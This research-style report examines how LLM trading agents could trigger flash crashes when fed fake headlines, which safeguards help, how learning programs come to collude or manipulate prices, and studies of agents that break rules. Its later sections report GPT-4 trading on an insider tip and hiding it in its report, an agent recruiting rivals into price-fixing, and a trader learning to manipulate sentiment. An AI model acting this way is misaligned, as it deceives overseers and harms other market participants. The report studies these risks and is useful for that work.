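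Without news, the models differed in whether they sold, bought or did nothing when the price fell. With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of the whole position.

Changing the news story or the prompt made little difference. The researchers replaced the SEC story with a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation, and tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarize the market and a risk manager urges caution. With every combination of story and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. Without a headline, the longer prompt led to a sale in only four or five of 27 cases. An agent that has several roles but leaves the final trade to a single LLM would therefore probably react much as these did.

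Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices.

| What the model read | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet (2013) | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion (2023) | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
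| Fake Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna almost always held after the second and third hoaxes, as a careful trader would, and nearly all of its answers said the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex press release, and usually on the SEC report, which had no source. Whether it sells depends on the type of story, and an attacker could find out which types work by asking it.

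When the researchers gave Gemini the original Associated Press tweet, which named Barack Obama, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When they changed "Barack Obama" to "the President," it sold in 96%. Gemini seems to have remembered the event, so tests on famous hoaxes can understate how often a model would fall for a new one.

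### How the simulated market works

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single asset worth $100, in one-second steps. Sales move the price further in turbulent conditions, and value traders, who know what the asset is worth, buy when it gets cheap.

Each AI agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and decides once every 240 seconds, about as fast as TradingAgents. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. At each decision, the probability that an agent buys or sells is based on how often its LLM did so in the tests, given the recent price change, the investor's profit or loss and any headline. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

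Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15, because 14 of the 15 published designs the researchers reviewed read news. By itself, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowers the price by 2.6%.
- Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which by itself causes a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 one.

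A little arithmetic shows why speed matters so much in this market. The price stops falling when value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them. They buy 80 a second per dollar of discount, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

| Seller | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Fall by the formula | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary large sale | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
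| Outside crash | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after the headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The 400 agents sell slightly fewer shares than the ordinary large seller, but in less than half the time, and the price falls almost four times as far. The formula accounts for a little over half of that fall. The rest probably occurs because several 300-share orders can land within the same few seconds, and each one moves the price further when the price is already swinging.

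### What the agents did to the market

Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With 100 agents that trade like DeepSeek's model, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

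In a typical run with 400 agents, the price stays at $100 for four minutes after the headline while the agents process it. It then drops to about $91 and recovers within minutes as value traders buy. The agents sell 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below what the shares are worth. On average, the investors lose 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing, and most of that loss comes from their own agents' selling.

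Agents can cause a crash without a headline if their model tends to sell when prices fall. The ordinary large sale, which the market would otherwise absorb, turned into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents did some buying as prices fell, so it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents, which never trade on price alone, had no effect.

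The agents also made the outside crash worse. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the 9.2% fall to 13.8%. When there were 400 of them the price fell 17.3%, and 800 of them pushed it down 23.7%, while the same number of Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 11.6%.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The agents' behavior in each situation is based on only nine answers, so the researchers redrew those answers at random 30 times to test how much the results varied. The outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in nine out of ten redraws. With 800 Gemini agents, the ordinary sale led to a crash in anywhere from none of the runs to all of them, so that result is very weak evidence. The headline results are the most reliable because the models' answers about headlines were nearly unanimous.

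The researchers also checked whether a table of past answers was a fair substitute for an LLM. They had Luna make each agent's decisions live during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the table.

### Which safeguards worked

With 400 agents in the market, Wang and Saxena tested controls that work outside the LLM. The order freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes once the price falls unusually fast, by more than three times its normal one-minute variation. The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The second-source rule lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it. They also modeled the single-stock pause that US exchanges use. The table gives the average deepest price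 fall with DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

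The freeze did best overall. It works without identifying why the price is falling or waiting for an LLM. The second-source rule stopped the headline crash completely but did nothing about agents that sell because the price is falling. The rule also has to work nearly every time. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs.

The single-stock pause never triggered in 300 headline runs, because its price band moves down with the market when selling is spread over several minutes. In the outside crash, it triggered about twice per run and prevented roughly half of the extra fall.

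The most useful result is that a hard limit can turn a shock into a crash. Wang and Saxena's version freezes an agent's trading and leaves it holding its shares. They also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares when the loss reaches 3%. This is a sensible instruction for one investor to give an agent, but a terrible one if 400 investors in the same stock give it at once. With the stop-loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks became collapses of more than half the price, because the first sales pushed more agents past 3% and their sales pushed others past it. The freeze didn't help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

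Freezing orders helped investors in this market even when the bad news was true. When the asset's real value dropped by 8%, agents without safeguards pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held on. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But the simulated price adjusts to true news whether or not the agents sell. In a real market where prices adjust slowly to news, a frozen agent could miss a chance to sell at a good price.

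The simulation was also an easy test of the freeze. Its random price moves follow a bell curve, so large moves are very rare unless someone is selling heavily. Real prices jump far more often than a bell curve predicts, so a freeze with the same threshold would probably go off more often in a real market. Even in the simulation, it stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times in a calm hour, when nothing was wrong except that the agents' own trades were moving the price. Every agent in these tests also had the same freeze, whereas a real broker that introduced one would still be exposed to sellers at other brokers that hadn't.

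### Would it happen in a real stock?

The simulated market is thin. Selling $12 million over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%, which would be normal for a lightly traded company but not for Microsoft. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed for a crash rises in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run, which they note is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts.

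That comparison makes the danger look much closer than it is. Each simulated agent controls 300 shares at $100, or $30,000, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents would have $45 million, about 18% of all the money in Robinhood agent accounts in October. Even in the thin market, the 300 agents that always cause a crash hold $9 million, as much as 5,300 average accounts with all their money in one stock. This could happen to a small company that agents favor, but it would take an unusual concentration of money.

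The timing of agents' decisions matters about as much as their money. Real agents don't share a four-minute cycle. When each simulated agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs instead of 100%, and 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Many real agents check the news a few times a day, which would spread their sales out much further. But agents that make a single call to a model would be faster than the simulated ones. When the simulated agents decided every 60 seconds, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, compared with 17.3% at 240 seconds, because the faster agents were selling while the price was still falling.

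A third assumption is that agents sell everything at once. When each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one cycle, 200 agents no longer crashed the market at all, though 400 still did every time. The prompt also let models specify only a direction and a number of shares, not a minimum price. An agent with ordinary brokerage tools could set one, and a few hundred agents that refused to sell below $97 would struggle to push the price to $91.

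Variety among agents gave only limited protection against crashes. Crashes were as common with an even mix of the three models as with DeepSeek's alone, although the outside crash was milder because Luna ignored prices. Giving agents different investor personalities, such as a long-term saver and a day trader, cut headline crashes with 200 agents to 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. Personalities also led Luna to sell into falls when it played a momentum trader, someone who buys what is rising and sells what is falling. With 400 agents, this turned the ordinary large sale into a crash in every run.

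Some of the simplifications understate the danger. The value traders always know that the asset is worth $100, never run out of money and never hesitate. After a report of accounting fraud, real buyers would want to know whether it was true before they bought. With 400 agents, the outside crash reached 31.6% when there were half as many value traders and 8.6% when there were twice as many. So ordinary investors' willingness to buy affects the outcome at least as much as the choice of LLM, and nobody can measure that willingness in advance.

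The experiment is good evidence that LLM agents can crash a small stock if they have a lot of money in it and react within a few minutes of one another. It is weak evidence about large stocks, where the agents don't yet have nearly enough money to cause a crash.

### Selling by rule

Most people's savings aren't in one small stock, and an agent that manages a diversified portfolio may sell because of a risk rule rather than a headline. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) modeled thousands of household portfolios that AI agents manage day by day, using 20 large US stocks and their real returns from 1990 to 2022.

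These agents are formulas, not LLMs, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions about which stocks to favor on measurements of real models. Half of the agents hold fewer shares whenever prices swing more than a set amount, and 30% halve their shareholdings once the portfolio has lost 15%. These rules resemble the portfolio insurance of October 1987, when funds worth $60–90 billion followed formulas for selling as prices fell.

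Kohli's main result is that similar opinions and similar risk rules do different kinds of damage. Risk rules make agents sell everything at once, while opinions mostly move money between stocks. An agent that likes chipmakers sells something else to buy them, so if many agents agree, chipmakers become too expensive and other shares too cheap, but the market as a whole hardly moves. When Kohli made the agents' opinions much stronger, these distortions between stocks grew from 3.3% to 4.5% in bad weeks, while the agents' effect on the whole market stayed just under 2%.

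In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling was no worse with one AI company than with ten. But a faulty model did much more damage when more agents used it. A burst of false pessimism in a model serving 80% of agents lowered the whole market by about 1%, compared with 0.2% for a model serving 10%.

There is some evidence of the first kind of crowding outside simulations. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs and found that the portfolios were undiversified and leaned toward large companies whose shares had been rising. The choices depended mainly on how much media attention a company received. The preference for large companies is reassuring for small ones, since crowding into large companies is much less likely to cause a crash, but the influence of media attention means that agents' favorites may all be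 in the news at the same time.

To see how much the selling rules could feed on themselves, suppose the price falls by 1% and the rules respond with sales that lower it by a further κ%. Those sales trigger more sales, which lower it by κ² %, and so on. The total is

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

The fall doubles if κ is 0.5, is five times as large at 0.8, and never stops at 1. In a deliberately harsh version of the model, where every agent had a risk rule and price impact rose in proportion to the size of the sale, κ reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to the fall. Kohli's usual version is gentler, because a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Most of the damage therefore came from many agents selling at once, and the loop added little.

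A different assumption about how far buyers retreat under stress could overturn this result. When Kohli let buyers retreat in stressful periods, so that each sale moved the price at most twice as far as it otherwise would, the market held up. When the limit was three times, one of three simulated markets collapsed. Wang and Saxena set the limit at five times. The rate at which buyers disappear in a crisis is probably the most important number in both models, and it is the hardest to estimate because severe crises are rare.

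The effect was modest at the levels of adoption Kohli considered. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents managing 1% of the market pushed it down by at least 0.6%, and agents managing 15% pushed it down by at least 2.2%. Because the agents check their rules every day and sell immediately, they did about 1.5 to 2 times as much damage as an automated adviser with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month. Ordinary measures of volatility barely changed, so a regulator watching those would have missed the problem.

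Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents added. With 10% of the market, the agents would have deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of almost 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final fall was slightly smaller than without them. So the danger is in fast crashes, where everyone's rules trigger within days of each other. The replays keep the recorded prices fixed and assume nobody else would have behaved differently, so the exact figures are unreliable.

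Even 1% of the US stock market would be more than $500 billion, or about 2,000 times the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Kohli's scenarios describe what could happen if established advisers handed their clients' portfolios to agents. One digital advice platform reports $344.6 billion.

### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy on identical simulated markets with 5% of the market in agents' hands.

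| Remedy | Change in the agents' worst market-wide effect |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI companies | About zero |
| Add random noise to each agent's opinions | Up to 12% worse |
| Spread large sales over five days | 24% smaller |
| Give agents different thresholds for their risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Limit agents' total trading when it surges | 27% to 59% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

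Using different models didn't help, for the reason above. Random noise backfired because agents traded far more, which cost their clients as much as 2.3% a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients and cut the effect by about 60% to 70% in all 14 variations of the model that Kohli tried.

The best remedy also depends on what triggers the rule. For rules triggered by price swings, giving agents different thresholds worked best, because they all see the same swings. For rules triggered by losses, slowing down the sales worked better, because clients hold different mixes of shares and cash, so their losses already reach the threshold at different times.

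Results from both models support controls on orders more than a greater variety of AI models. Kohli's remedies need someone to coordinate them, though. A broker can vary its own customers' thresholds, but a limit on all agents' trading requires totals from every platform. Kohli proposes that platforms add up their customers' trades under encryption, so that a regulator sees only the total. The calculation works in the simulation, but competing brokers would have to agree to take part.

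The model leaves out traders who might anticipate the selling. Real hedge funds would try to predict when the agents' rules were about to trigger sales. Some would buy the cheap shares, which would soften the fall, and others would sell before the agents did, which would make it worse.

### Markets made entirely of language models

Unlike those two simulations, the one in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) has an order book in which LLMs post offers for each other to accept. The LLMs trade in rounds, and a sentence or two of instructions makes each one a value investor, a momentum trader, a market maker or some other type. The agents followed their instructions even when they were losing money. Depending on the mix of instructions, the market produced bubbles, slow reactions to news or prices close to fair value.

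That obedience could ease a crash or worsen it. An LLM told to buy undervalued shares will keep buying when a human might lose their nerve, which helps support a falling market. But Lopez-Lira instructs market makers to set the gap between their buying and selling prices in proportion to volatility. A market maker that follows this faithfully will offer worse prices just when traders are rushing to sell.

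One example is also relevant to the whole-position sales in Wang and Saxena's experiment. An agent playing a speculator worked out that a share was worth $28 while it traded at $29. The agent offered to sell only 1,000 of its 10,000 shares, at $29.50 or more. This shows that LLMs will use price limits when the software lets them, but it was one decision in a calm market with no alarming headline, so it doesn't show that agents would be this patient in a panic.

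*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a social network. Its 100 GPT-4o agents had personalities based on real users of a Chinese investment site, and they traded for five simulated months while reading and reposting one another's messages. One chain of posts shows how an opinion can harden as it spreads. The first agent wrote that it was excited about a telecoms company's prospects but "low-key nervous" about the economy. Two weeks and several reposts later, the message was that the company's prospects were hard to ignore and the economy was a minor reservation. In larger runs with up to 1,000 agents, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, optimism spread until it drove up prices, and the higher prices then seemed to justify the optimism.

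Price changes in TwinMarket share several patterns with those in real markets. For example, extreme moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, and volatility tends to rise after prices fall. Matching these patterns is a fairly easy test, because much simpler models without LLMs can do it. Yang and colleagues also designed their agents to imitate human behavior, including overconfidence, so their bubbles may be better evidence about human investors than about software that customers have told to make money.

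Speed is the main thing missing from the LLM markets. Lopez-Lira's agents take turns because LLMs are too slow to trade in real time, so fast firms can't trade ahead of slower ones, as high-frequency traders did in 2010. Wang and Saxena do model time, but they use a formula in place of the order book and the market makers. They suggest next building a simulator with a realistic exchange and a mix of agents, in which researchers could control how many of the agents an attacker has compromised.

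## Can trading agents learn to collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

The simulated agents that crashed a market lost money for their owners. A program that learns from its own profits would tend to drop a habit like that, but it might pick up others that make its owner money at other traders' expense, such as competing less hard or manipulating prices. In simulations, economists have seen simple programs learn both without being told to. LLM agents raise a further worry because their training data describes cartels and insider trading, so they can infer that these are profitable.

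### How two programs learn not to compete

Suppose two funds' programs both know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. Each program can buy 300 shares or 400.

| A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 400 | 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
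| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

The two funds earn the most together if each buys 300. But whatever one fund does, the other earns more by buying 400. If they meet only once, each should buy 400 and earn $1,600, which is the competitive outcome.

If they meet every day, buying 300 can pay, and a program can find this out through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

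new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and ρ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest Q-value. Occasionally it picks one at random to explore, and it does this less often as training goes on.

Let α be 0.1 and ρ be 0.9, and let the situation be yesterday's final price. Suppose both programs buy 300 after a price of $106 and 400 after anything higher. If both buy 300 every day, each earns a long-run value of $18,000 ($1,800 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If both buy 400 every day, that value is $16,000. One day A tries 400 after a $106 day. It earns $2,000, but the price reaches $107, so both programs buy 400 from then on. The term in brackets is $2,000 + 0.9 × $16,000 = $16,400. If A's old estimate for buying 400 was $18,500, the update lowers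 it to $18,290, and more attempts would pull it toward $16,400. Once it drops below $18,000, A chooses 300, even if neither program has any information that the other exists.

To measure how far programs get toward acting as one firm, economists use a collusion index:

(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the two programs above averaged $1,750 a day, they would score 0.75.

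The index became standard through *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Markets with two programs scored about 0.85, those with three scored 0.64 and those with four scored 0.56. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually rose again over the next rounds. This response persuaded many economists that the programs were colluding, because programs that had merely failed to find the competitive price would not be expected to retaliate.

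### Speculators who hold back

Traders on an exchange see one price that combines everyone's orders, so cheating on a collusive arrangement ought to be harder to spot than it is among shops, which can see each other's prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether collusion survives in such a market.

Each round of the model has a new asset whose value becomes known at the end. Two or more speculators know that value from the start. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is low. They could be small investors who follow charts, or institutions hedging a risk. A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. It sets a price that balances two aims, staying close to the true value and avoiding a large stock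 of the asset. A speculator earns the gap between value and price on every share it buys.

The economists replaced the speculators with independent Q-learning programs. Each program received the current value, the previous value and the previous price. Across a wide range of settings, the programs traded less aggressively and earned more than competitors would. In some settings they earned almost as much as a full cartel would, according to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

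The programs reached this result in two ways, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity."

Under "artificial intelligence," the programs learn to trade cautiously or boldly depending on how much the price moved in the previous round. Early in training, they all trade more or less at random, and bold trading is profitable against random rivals. As the randomness fades, the programs all trade boldly and their profits fall to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that caution earns more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. They settle into caution after such rounds, which makes moderate price moves more common. After a large price move, they all return to bold trading because it is still the best choice there, and this punishes any program that abandons caution.

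A trigger works only if programs can tell from the price what their rivals did. In the example above, a program that buys 400 shares instead of 300 raises the price from $106 to $107. That extra dollar stands out if noise traders typically shift the price by ten cents, but is hard to detect if they shift it by $3. The trigger also needs plenty of information-insensitive investors. Without them, speculators have to trade very cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so the price carries too little information for rivals to detect cheating.

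Under "artificial stupidity," the programs learn to underrate bold trading. Suppose noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a bold program. The price overshoots, the program takes a large loss, and its estimate for bold trading plunges. It then avoids bold trading, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Good luck doesn't create a lasting bias in the other direction, because a program that overrates an action keeps using it and soon corrects its estimate. When every program underrates bold trading, they all trade cautiously and all profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this bias "over-pruning."

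| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little random trading and many information-insensitive investors | Much random trading, or few information-insensitive investors |
| What keeps profits high | Bold trading after a large price response | Each program's mistaken belief that bold trading pays badly |
| Effect of fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
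| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More collusion | Little change |

Either way, the market got worse for everyone else. Prices were less accurate and reflected less of what the speculators knew, and liquidity fell. In the two-fund example, cautious buying leaves a share worth $112 priced at $106, while competition would have raised the price to $108.

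It is less clear whether this could contribute to a crash. Dou (2025) links lower liquidity to scarcer funding for traders and then to an unstable market in his slides, but he takes the later links from existing studies. The simulations have no lenders and no crash. As a rough estimate of the size, value traders in Wang and Saxena's simulated market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of discount. If they held back by a quarter, as the two cautious programs do, they would buy 60, and the same selling would push the price down by a third more. Programs that use price triggers might partly undo this, since they would treat a violent price move as cheating and start trading boldly, possibly just when the market needed it. Over-pruned programs, however, would keep holding back.

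Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" itself. He complains that Dou and colleagues' paper uses variants of it 322 times while denying any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about over-pruning, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion in Calvano's terminology. Other traders lose about as much whatever the behavior is called, but the label could matter a great deal in court.

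### Would it happen in a real market?

Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on stable strategies. If each round were a trading day, that would take more than 3,000 years. If each round took 2.9 milliseconds, the decision time of the reinforcement-learning market maker described earlier, it would take about 41 minutes. The actual time depends on how soon a program learns whether a trade made money, and on whether market conditions stay stable long enough for what it learned to remain true.

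Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in a simulator, but this may also prevent the collusion. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pricing programs until they colluded and then matched them with opponents they had not trained against. The programs went back to competing because each had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. Two trading firms that train their programs in private are in the same position unless the programs keep learning after launch. Collusion survived when the economists restricted the programs' choices, so firms with similar, simple designs would be a greater worry.

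Another objection is that Q-learning is too primitive to represent modern trading software. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices are much more competitive when programs also work out what their other options would have earned. This is a serious problem for collusion through over-pruning, because a trading firm has price records and a decent estimate of its own price impact, so it can calculate that buying 400 shares would have paid better than 300. Dou and colleagues respond that such methods go wrong when their assumptions about how the market works are wrong. They also chose Q-learning because it is widely used in practice and underlies many more advanced methods. Even so, over-pruning reduces each firm's own profit, so the better firms would probably train it away. Collusion through price triggers is more likely to last because a firm that abandons them loses money.

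Both mechanisms depend on the number of competitors. Thousands of firms can trade a popular share, but only a few may be fast or well informed enough to matter. In the E-mini records from 2010, 16 accounts did about a third of all trading. Market making is similarly concentrated. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found that Q-learning programs acting as market makers charged more than the competitive price, though the gap shrank as more programs joined.

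The best evidence from outside simulations comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all of them seemed to have adopted it. The economists inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, and local petrol markets are very different from stock exchanges. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without some weakening of competition.

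LLMs weaken the objection about training time, because they don't start from random choices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, though nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

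LLMs have also colluded in double auctions, the kind that exchanges run. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that LLM sellers were more inclined to collude when they could message one another, and that the tendency varied by model. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited rival agents into fixing prices in a simulated vending-machine business after being told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Both results depended mostly on agents talking to each other, which they can't do in words through an order book.

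### Pushing prices to fool trend followers

Colluding speculators who trade too little make a market sluggish, but trading too much together could make it unstable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji examine the second possibility in a follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, which concerns programs that look several steps ahead. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

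The speculators share the market with two other groups. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs bet on prices returning to normal but have limited money. The speculators buy together, the rise draws in the trend followers, and the speculators then sell together at the higher price. The strategy also works in reverse, with a slump instead of a bubble. The programs learn to coordinate on whole price paths. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls the learning method "coupled Q-learning" and contrasts it with the "reactive" kind in the earlier study.

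A made-up example shows where the profit comes from. Suppose every 10,000 shares bought raise a stock's $100 price by $1, and trend followers buy 20,000 shares for every $1 rise.

| Step | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two speculators buy 5,000 shares each | $100 → $101 | They pay $100.50 on average |
| Trend followers react and buy 20,000 | $101 → $103 | They pay $102 on average |
| The speculators sell all 10,000 | $103 → $102 | They receive $102.50 on average |
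| Trend followers give up and sell | $102 → $100 | They receive $101 on average |

The two speculators make $10,000 each, and the trend followers lose the full $20,000. A speculator working alone would raise the price by only 50 cents, attract half as many trend followers and make $5,000, half what each makes when both take part. The strategy fails if arbitrageurs sell enough at $101 to stop the rise, so it depends on their having limited money.

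The underlying idea is much older than AI trading. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed decades ago that well-informed speculators may profit by encouraging trend followers instead of correcting the price. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents in markets where a formula sets the price, as on many crypto exchanges. Its equations have tipping points, so the same agents can end up amplifying trends or not, depending partly on where their learning starts. Market makers in the model also stop supplying liquidity at a certain threshold, and they return only after conditions improve well beyond it.

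This is the result most relevant to crashes, because the programs profit from moving the price away from the asset's value. It also assumes a crowd of trend followers who keep falling for the manipulation, which real speculators can't be sure of. The LLM traders that Ouyang and Sui tested did expect recent price changes to continue, so AI agents in small investors' accounts could conceivably supply that crowd for other agents to exploit.

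Manipulation can also be profitable for a single program if large orders move the price less per share than small ones. Suppose, as in Kohli's usual model, that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, and that the move lasts. If a purchase of 100 shares raises the price by 10 cents, four such purchases raise it by 40 cents, while one sale of 400 shares lowers it by only 20. If each order trades halfway between the old price and the new one, the program buys at an average of 20 cents above the starting price and sells at 30 cents above it, for a profit of $40.

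*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether a reinforcement-learning program can find manipulation strategies from a limited sample of trades, and shows how learning algorithms can exploit quirks in price impact, the effect of trades on prices. It builds on work by Cartea and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that a program rewarded only for profit may learn to manipulate prices even if its designers never intended it. In a real market, fees and the tendency of prices to drift back after a trade would wipe out many of the profits from these strategies. But a program trained in a simulator with a careless price-impact formula would learn to manipulate prices, and might then try it with real money.

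Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to study spoofing, the practice for which Sarao went to jail. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modeled spoofers as learners to find out what encourages them and to help regulators predict their behavior. The study is weaker evidence that an ordinary trading program would start spoofing by itself.

### Agents that break rules they understand

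A Q-learning program has no idea that a rule exists. An LLM agent usually does, so its misconduct looks more like a person's.

The best-known demonstration came in late 2023 from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They made GPT-4 the trading agent of a struggling fictional firm, and a message from its manager pressed it to improve results. Then a colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger and warned that management would not approve of trading on the information. In roughly three-quarters of runs, GPT-4 bought the shares anyway. When it reported to its manager, it usually left out the tip and gave a reason based on public information. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers eased the pressure or told it more firmly not to break the law, but it didn't always stop.

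The experiment shows that an LLM can do this without an instruction to cheat. It doesn't show how often today's agents would do it in ordinary work, because the researchers built the scenario to tempt the model and GPT-4 is now old. In a later, broader test, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked a range of LLMs to play the chief executive of a financial company and decide whether to use customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so. Their willingness also varied with expected profits and with how strict the regulation was, much as economic theory predicts for people. This is mildly encouraging, because it means rules and penalties written into the instructions have some effect.

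GPT-4's lying may matter more than the trade itself, because a compliance officer who read only its report would have found a sensible trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks an agent's own account of its reasons as the weakest kind of evidence and recommends that firms never sign off based on that account alone.

An agent can also manipulate the information other traders rely on. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd trained a reinforcement-learning trader to maximize profit. The trader controlled a language model that wrote posts on a simulated social feed, which other traders read. Without being told to mislead anyone, it learned to adjust the tone of its posts to influence the other traders, which increased its profit.

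This is the clearest case of a program learning manipulation by itself, but Byrd's design made it possible by letting the trader post on social media and having the other traders pay attention to its posts. Few trading programs at real firms can post on social media, but LLM agents with general computer access often can, and earlier experiments found that one-sided commentary easily sways LLM traders. A firm can block this kind of manipulation fairly easily by not letting its trading agent publish.

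### Could a program learn that stress pays?

The Bank of England has suggested that models might learn to profit from market stress and so act to make it more likely, which goes further than any of these experiments. Hall explained the reasoning in his 2024 speech, using two imaginary trading programs.

"Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades toward that value. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do, for example by spotting a fund that has to sell, and trades ahead of them. Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val but help Flo. Hall argued that if Flo found it made its largest profits in unstable markets, it would have an incentive to amplify any shock. That incentive might stay hidden until a shock hit.

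Hall called this an extended thought experiment and said he was describing future risks, not something he saw in the market. He added that trading firms were being cautious. The Dutch regulator had found that firms trading their own money mostly used simple statistical models and hadn't moved to neural networks. The one study he cited on learned collusion was an earlier version of Dou and colleagues' paper, which supports his argument about collusion but doesn't address whether agents could amplify crashes.

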